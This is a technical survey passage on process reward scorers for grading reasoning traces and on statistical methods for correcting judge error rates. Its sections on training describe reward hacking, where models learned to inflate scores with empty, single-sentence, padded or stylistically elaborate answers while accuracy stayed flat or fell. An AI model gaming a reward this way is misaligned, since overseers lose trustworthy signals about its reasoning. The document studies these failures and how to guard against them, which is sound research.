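Process scores can help more when they guide the search step by step. Zhang and colleagues had a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model extend only the most promising partial solutions. Going from 4 to 100 samples raised accuracy on MATH problems from 51.8 to 58.0 per cent with the ordinary process scorer and from 54.1 to 63.0 per cent with their own. Agrawal and colleagues also report better results in selection and guided search after reducing false passes with PRISM.

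A scorer that selects answers well in one subject may not do so in another. Iyengar tested a score called Weaver, which combines several judges and reward models. On MATH problems, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93 per cent accuracy, well above selection by judges alone. On GPQA, the same method gave only about 43 per cent, less than a single judge call.

### What training does to the scores

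In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a reward rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of writing trace $y$, $s(y)$ is its score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model under this objective writes $y$ with probability

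$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\lambda}$$

Agrawal and colleagues use this formula to explain why false passes are dangerous in training. The exponential turns a slightly higher score into a much higher probability. In the invented example, $\lambda=0.1$ would raise the share of sound traces from 40 to 81 per cent, so training would help. With $\lambda=0.05$, the ten overrated traces would grow from 1 to 57 per cent of the output, and only 51 per cent of traces would be sound. With $\lambda=0.02$, nearly all the output would be overrated.

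Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, using a process scorer as the only reward. With the 1.5B Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 per cent. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions.

When a model was trained with Qwen's 7B scorer, its score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and its accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for the first wrong step has no error to penalize.

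The researchers then asked how much of the Skywork gain came from style. They rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.246 |
| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169, or 43 per cent, of that gain. If the whole gain had come from better mathematics, rephrasing should have left the score almost unchanged.

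The 43 per cent is a rough estimate because the comparison doesn't test whether rephrasing also lowers the scores of the original model's solutions. The remaining 57 per cent may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed. The scorer may have been rewarding length and layout, which rephrasing preserves.

The experiment also used one small model and very few problems. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so 3 to 4 per cent accuracy means solving about one. A 1.5B model rarely solves any of them, which left few correct solutions for training to reinforce. These runs show that a score can rise without accuracy improving, but they are a poor test of whether process scores could help a model on problems within its reach.

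People can also inflate a scorer's results deliberately, so a high score on a trace from someone who benefits from it needs independent checking.

### The same failure in larger experiments

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found similar behaviour with 1.5B and 7B models on easier problems, and repeated each run three times. They built two scorers from the same 14B model and the same PRM800K traces. They trained one on the human labels and the other, without labels, on the probabilities that a language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step.

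Training against the human-labelled scorer collapsed for every model tested. The 7B mathematics model failed in under 50 training steps and the 1.5B one after several hundred. Both ended up writing empty or extremely short answers, which the scorer rated at about 0.65. With the label-free scorer, both mathematics models finished training without collapsing. A general 7B model did collapse with that scorer, but its answers consisted of one correct opening step, which the scorer rated at 0.94 to 0.99.

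The label-free scorer was worse at finding errors, with an average ProcessBench F1 of about 48, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's 7B scorer. Gadetsky and colleagues suspected that the pattern of labels caused the difference in training results, so they trained a third scorer in the ordinary way on labels from the label-free one. With this scorer, the empty answers disappeared, but the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

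How training combines the step scores may influence which trick a model learns. If the reward depends on the lowest step score, as it did in these runs, an extra step can lower the reward but never raise it, which favours short answers. If training adds up positive step scores, extra steps raise the reward. Zhang and colleagues saw ordinary process scorers push a model towards long, repetitive text while its accuracy fell. Their own scorer stayed stable. It rewards each step with the logarithm of the estimated chance that the step is correct, which is never above zero, so repeating a step can't increase the total. They credit the way their scorer links steps to the outcome, but the lack of positive rewards may also have helped.

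These experiments tracked accuracy on final answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can also measure the quality of an explanation. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the program calculated exactly which facts had determined the decision. The researchers trained a 4B model against deliberately flawed, mostly hand-built checkers and used the program to measure the quality of its explanations during training.

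One checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it couldn't detect irrelevant ones, and the model learned to add them. In one late example, the model cited eight facts when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact measure instead raised quality to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

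The kind of mistake mattered as well as the number. Random noise mostly weakened the training signal, but when a checker consistently overrated one habit, the model learned that habit. In repeat experiments in other settings, the direction of this damage was the same, but its size varied. The checkers weren't trained process scorers, so the result supports the general mechanism more than any prediction about a particular scorer.

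### When process scores improve training

Zhang and colleagues' scorer improved a 7B Qwen mathematics model about as much as checking its final answers did, and using both improved it more. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the three largest of their six test sets.

| Reward during training | MATH | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process scorer | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 |
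| Answer checks | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues' scorer | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| Their scorer and answer checks | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 |

Adding answer checks also helped on two of the three smaller sets, but on the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 43.3 to 33.3 per cent, a difference of three problems.

Gadetsky and colleagues got a similar result with their label-free scorer. The 1.5B mathematics model averaged 47.3 per cent on the same three benchmarks when trained with this scorer, compared with 43.2 per cent when trained with answer checks. Even the human-labelled scorer produced a better model than answer checks did, if training stopped before the collapse.

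Agrawal and colleagues compared PRISM with the scorer it started from as rewards for training a 1.5B model. The model trained with PRISM solved 42.5 per cent of grade-school problems, against 31.2 per cent for the model trained with the original scorer. The difference on MATH was under two points, and the PRISM-trained model did slightly worse on two harder sets. They don't report the model's scores before training, so these figures don't show whether either reward improved it.

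All these gains are in final answers, so they don't show whether the models' arguments became sounder.

### Safeguards during training

Combining a process scorer with answer checks is the most common safeguard. An empty answer can't pass an answer check, however highly the scorer rates it. But when Gadetsky and colleagues checked answers on only 10 per cent of the training problems, the checks didn't reliably prevent the collapse. In one case the model collapsed earlier with the checks than without them. The researchers suggest that checking more answers or giving the checks more weight might work better. Answer checks also protect accuracy more than trace quality.

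Published work on large models also relies on rewards that a program can check. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way, and Gadetsky and colleagues cite the R1 report when they describe models exploiting a learned reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict how an environment will respond to an agent, and part of the reward comes from a prompted judge. The model learned to praise its own output, so the developers separated the prediction from any surrounding text and based a fraction of the reward on fixed rules, which the judge's biases can't affect.

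Outside mathematics and code, such rules are harder to write. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Developers can still watch for warning signs. In the collapses that Gadetsky and colleagues recorded, the score jumped while the answers became much shorter, and in Zhang and colleagues' runs the text became repetitive. Stopping training when these signs appear preserves a usable model, but subtler changes, such as the elaborate style in Tiwari and colleagues' first run, may produce no sudden jump.

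Another option is to study the reward before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to overrate or underrate explanations. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow. The method needs examples of known quality, which are scarce for most kinds of reasoning.

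### Why the same scorer can't judge the result

The Skywork scorer's score for Tiwari and colleagues' trained model rose from 0.25 to 0.64 on new problems. Anyone using that scorer to evaluate the model would have concluded that its reasoning had improved greatly, because the score doesn't distinguish this case from a real improvement like the one Zhang and colleagues achieved. In both cases, training pushed the score up directly, so we'd expect a higher score whether or not the reasoning got better.

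The same problem affects comparisons between models. If one developer has trained a model against a scorer and another hasn't, the first model has an advantage on that scorer that may have nothing to do with its reasoning. Training on data that the scorer filtered can give a weaker form of this advantage, because the model learns from traces the scorer rated highly.

Selecting answers by score changes which traces people see, without changing the model. The best of 64 traces will have a high score almost by definition, so its score mostly reflects how many traces were sampled. An evaluator who wants to measure how well the model usually reasons has to look at traces drawn without regard to their scores.

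Switching to a second scorer helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Checking answers doesn't depend on the scorer, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound. To judge the reasoning, the evaluator needs people to grade a random sample of the new model's traces without seeing the scores.

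## How can a scorer be tested and corrected before it is used as a judge?

Suppose a developer runs a process scorer on 10,000 traces in which a new model solves physics problems, and the scorer passes 80 per cent of them. The share that are sound may differ from 80 per cent, because the scorer can wrongly pass or fail a trace. Its error rates change with the subject and with the model that wrote the traces, so published rates may not apply here. The developer has to measure the error rates on these traces and use them to correct the 80 per cent.

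### Decide what a pass should mean

Published labelling rules disagree about skipped steps and about errors that the model later corrects, so the developer needs a written rule for both. Someone auditing whether an argument supports its conclusion might fail a trace that skips an essential step and pass one in which the model genuinely corrects an error. The rule for combining step scores should fit that choice, so taking the minimum is unsuitable if corrected traces should pass.

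Two people then apply the written rule separately to a small pilot sample. If they often disagree, their labels can't show whether the scorer is right. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a model as a judge only where people reach a Cohen's kappa of about 0.61 with each other. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

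The developer should choose the threshold, or the wording of a judge's prompt, on traces that are not used in the final test. Arawjo likens later adjustments to p-hacking because they fit the judge to the labelled traces and make its error rates look too low.

### Label a random sample

The test sample should be a random selection of the traces that the scorer will judge. People who can't see the scores label each trace as sound or flawed. In each flawed trace, they also mark the first wrong step and explain the error in a sentence. The developer then calculates the share of sound traces that the scorer passes and the share of flawed traces that it passes. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because if 90 of 100 traces are sound, a scorer that passes everything is 90 per cent accurate.

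Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels for each condition, such as each model in a comparison, with 15 as the absolute minimum. Thirty labels are enough for the corrected statistical tests described below, but they give only a rough estimate of the false pass rate. If 8 of 30 traces are flawed and the scorer passes 3 of the 8, the 95 per cent interval for the false pass rate is about 14 to 69 per cent. Measuring a rate near 40 per cent to within 10 points takes about 92 flawed traces. If 27 per cent of the traces are flawed, the developer has to label about 340 to find that many.

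The time human annotation takes depends on the material. Half of the participants in the study by Sun and colleagues needed less than 38 minutes to solve three grade-school problems and evaluate nine solutions. Annotators spent hundreds of hours on the competition proofs in Hard2Verify.

Flawed traces are more common among low-scoring traces, so the developer can save effort by labelling a larger share of those. Each label then has to count in proportion to the number of traces it represents. If people label one in 10 low-scoring traces and one in 100 high-scoring ones, each label on a high-scoring trace counts ten times as much. The developer still has to label some high-scoring traces, because they include the false passes.

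### Change the reasoning and the answer separately

A random sample may contain few traces that reach the right answer through subtly flawed reasoning. Matched pairs, like the controlled sets that Sun and colleagues built, can supply more. In the pencil problem, changing "48 − 12 = 36" to "48 − 10 = 36" introduces an error but leaves the final answer at 18. A scorer that evaluates the reasoning should reject the changed trace.

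To change only the answer, the developer ends the flawed version with 19 instead of 18. The scorer should reject both versions. If it rejects the one ending in 19 much more often, the answer may be influencing the verdict. But the wrong answer is also a new error, so only a flag on the subtraction should count as finding the original flaw.

A few harmless rewordings show whether the scorer reacts to editing itself. The results from these pairs shouldn't go into the correction below, because the developer chose the flaws, which may occur at quite different rates in unedited traces.

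### Keep the judge out of selection and training

A scorer can't fairly judge traces if it was used to select them or to train the model that wrote them. Where possible, the judge should also have a different base model and source of labels from that scorer, because related scorers tend to make the same mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats the quality of feedback as something to evaluate separately from the model's ability.

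The traces that humans label also have to come from the final output. If the developer keeps the best of 16 traces for each problem, error rates measured on traces before that selection no longer apply.

### Correct the observed pass rate

Let $s$ be the share of sound traces that the scorer passes, $f$ the share of flawed traces that it passes, and $\theta$ the true share of sound traces. The observed pass rate is

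$$p=\theta s+(1-\theta)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

If the scorer passes 95 per cent of sound traces and 40 per cent of flawed ones, an observed 80 per cent means that about 73 per cent are sound:

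$$\theta=\frac{0.80-0.40}{0.95-0.40}=0.73$$

If the scorer passes 69 per cent of flawed traces, the same observed rate of 80 per cent means that only about 42 per cent of traces are sound. The second estimate is also much less stable. Dividing by $s-f$ magnifies any error in the observed rate, so an error of one percentage point moves the first estimate by about 1.8 points and the second by about 3.8.

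The two error rates are themselves estimates. With $n$ scored traces, and labels on $m_1$ sound and $m_0$ flawed ones, the variance of the corrected figure is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce a 95 per cent interval less than 10 points wide. This case is unusually easy because the observed pass rate and the false pass rate are both 30 per cent, so the estimate is zero and the interval can extend only upward. If the same judge passed half of the traces, an equally narrow interval would take nearly 900 labels, split equally between sound and flawed traces.

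### Combine the scores with the human labels

The developer could also ignore the scorer and report the share of sound traces in the random sample, which is often more precise than the correction. If a judge is equally accurate on sound and flawed traces, the correction can be more precise than the same number of human labels alone only if the judge gets at least 85 per cent of each kind right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes between chatbot responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

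Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses both sources. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the share of labelled traces that people judged sound, $\bar y$, and adjusts it:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}}-p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Suppose people find 71 per cent of the labelled traces sound. The scorer passes 78 per cent of all the labelled traces but 80 per cent of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly worse than average. The method multiplies this two-point difference by $\lambda$ and adds it to the human figure, so with $\lambda=0.7$ the estimate rises to 72.4 per cent. The method sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a useless scorer, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the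 estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

The table shows how much this helps. It gives the margin of error, in percentage points, for the two scorers above, calculated for 200 randomly chosen labels and 10,000 other traces that only the scorer has judged.

| Method | Scorer passes 40% of flawed traces | Scorer passes 69% of flawed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.2 | ±6.8 |
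| Error-rate correction | ±8.1 | ±20.4 |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 | ±6.5 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples of this kind.

Another way to express the gain is as a number of extra labels. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the scorer's verdicts and the human labels, $N_{\text{lab}}$ labels among $N$ traces are worth about

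$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

The first scorer has a $\rho^2$ of 0.38 and makes 200 labels as informative as about 316 would be without it. The second has a $\rho^2$ of 0.10 and makes 200 labels as informative as about 222. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge became clearly worthwhile at a $\rho^2$ of around 0.4 and wasn't worth using below 0.2.

PPI requires the labelled traces to be a random sample of the ones under evaluation. Suppose the developer labels traces in January and scores new ones in March, when a larger share are sound. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that PPI is biased in this case, while the error-rate correction still works if $s$ and $f$ are unchanged. That is plausible when the same model answers easier questions, but much less so when a different model writes the traces.

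### Measure each model separately when comparing two

Suppose 60 per cent of the traces from each of two models, A and B, are sound. The scorer passes 95 per cent of the sound traces from both, but it passes 40 per cent of A's flawed traces and 69 per cent of B's, perhaps because B writes more fluently. A's observed pass rate is then 73 per cent and B's is 85, so B appears to lead by 12 points when there is no difference. Correcting both figures with A's error rates widens the false lead to 21 points, with A estimated at 60 per cent and B at 81.

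*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
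| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using shared error rates gave the wrong winner, and the true value fell well outside the intervals. Using separate rates avoided this false confidence, but one interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Only PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though it overestimated the lead by about 10 points.

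Fiedler recommends reporting $s-f$ for each model, along with the difference between the two values. For Mistral Large, $s-f$ was 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, which is a clear warning. But a small difference doesn't guarantee that shared error rates are safe to use. On mathematics questions, neither judge's values differed significantly between the models, yet using shared error rates gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points when the two models were almost tied.

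A scorer that agrees well with people can still need correction. Arawjo had six language models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. The averages agreed well with human raters in one sample (kappa 0.66), but a standard test found a highly significant difference between topics ($p=0.0002$), while the human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference ($p=0.47$). After a PPI correction based on 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant ($p=0.31$). The study used essays, not reasoning traces, but a scorer that favours one model's style could produce a similar false difference between models.

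### Check the judge's reasons

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and may then fail when the material changes. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges gave the same reasons as people. They started with human comparisons of two responses in general conversation, code, science and several languages. GPT-5 split each person's explanation into separate points, and the team kept cases with three to seven points. Each judge chose a response and listed five main reasons for its choice. Another model matched these reasons one to one with the human points, and the judge's score was the share of human points it matched.

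The best of 19 models scored only around 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50 per cent lower. In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models picked the response that people preferred. o3 noticed that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, whereas o3-mini praised the emojis and clear labels and made none of the four points that people had made.

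Training a judge only on verdicts made its reasons match human reasons less well. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for matching human reasons. The resulting judge scored 37 per cent on matching reasons, compared with 25 per cent after training on verdicts alone, and its verdicts were also more accurate on two benchmarks.

A score of 0.4 is better than it looks. If people gave seven reasons, a judge limited to five can't score above 0.71, and it gets no credit for valid reasons they missed. A second person might also score well below 1. Comparing o3 with o3-mini is more informative, because both faced the same limits.

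A developer can run a similar check using labellers' written descriptions of each flaw. Each time a generative scorer or prompted judge rejects a flawed trace, the developer compares its stated reason with the labeller's. A discriminative scorer gives no reasons, so the developer can only check whether its lowest score falls on the step that labellers marked. A matching reason doesn't prove that the reason caused the verdict, but a judge that often rejects traces for imaginary faults is unlikely to stay accurate on new material.

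### Choose a judge by cost and kind of error

The timings below come from Lee and colleagues, who ran 14B scorers on MMLU-Pro traces. The errors are the most common ones in earlier tests.

| Judge | Time for a million traces | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative process scorer | 8 minutes | Passes many wrong or missing steps; rejects long sound traces |
| Generative process scorer | 8.5 hours | Raises more false alarms; rejects traces that recover from an error |
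| Generative outcome scorer | 16 hours | Can pass bad reasoning that reaches a right answer |
| Prompted frontier model | Varies with the model and the length of its checks | Can miss gaps when the answer is right |

The generative process scorer is faster than the outcome scorer because it stops at the first error. Lee and colleagues recommend discriminative process scorers for short traces when the step labels are clean and speed matters. They prefer generative outcome scorers for long traces or mixed subjects. An auditor of reasoning should give this preference less weight because it is based on final answers.

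A prompted frontier model can follow the developer's written rule and is the better choice for hard proofs, but it may be expensive. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning models used more tokens to grade flawed solutions with right answers than to solve the same problems. Checking each step is a better use of money than repeating a check of the whole trace. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, QwQ-32B scored 2.5 points higher on ProcessBench when it checked each step separately than when it took a vote over eight whole-trace checks at a similar cost.

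The formula for effective labels shows when a better judge is worth its price. Suppose a frontier model passes 95 per cent of sound traces and 17 per cent of flawed ones, the latter being close to Claude Fable 5's rate on planted flaws. With this model as the judge, the 200 human labels in the first example would be equivalent to about 514, compared with 316 with the process scorer. Producing the extra 200 or so labels by hand could take hundreds of hours of expert work for competition proofs, but only a day or so for school problems.

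A larger judge isn't always better, however. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that small verifiers sometimes matched large ones. It chose between them by their balanced accuracy on a validation set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Balanced accuracy equals $(1+s-f)/2$, so you can calculate it from the labelled sample you already have.

Results from answer selection can be misleading when the task is to grade a fixed set of traces. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that hybrid methods using discriminative scorers beat generative checking at practical compute budgets, because scoring used less computation and left more for sampling solutions. Generative checking did better once extra samples stopped helping. Grading a fixed set of traces involves no sampling of new solutions, so discriminative scorers lose that advantage.

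Combining judges helps when they catch different errors. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* averaged a score for the whole solution with a score built from separate checks of each step. The average selected better answers than either score alone. The step checks were stricter, so they rejected more correct answers, but the solutions they accepted were usually correct.

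For grading, the developer can test a combination of judges on the labelled sample. Suppose a trace passes only if both the process scorer and the frontier model accept it. If their false alarms are independent, about 90 per cent of sound traces pass. If their misses are also independent, only 7 per cent of flawed traces pass, and $s-f$ rises from 0.78 for the frontier model alone to 0.83. If the process scorer catches nothing that the frontier model misses, $s-f$ falls to 0.73, because the process scorer adds only false alarms. With these rates, adding the process scorer improves $s-f$ only if it catches more than about 28 per cent of the flawed traces that the frontier model misses.
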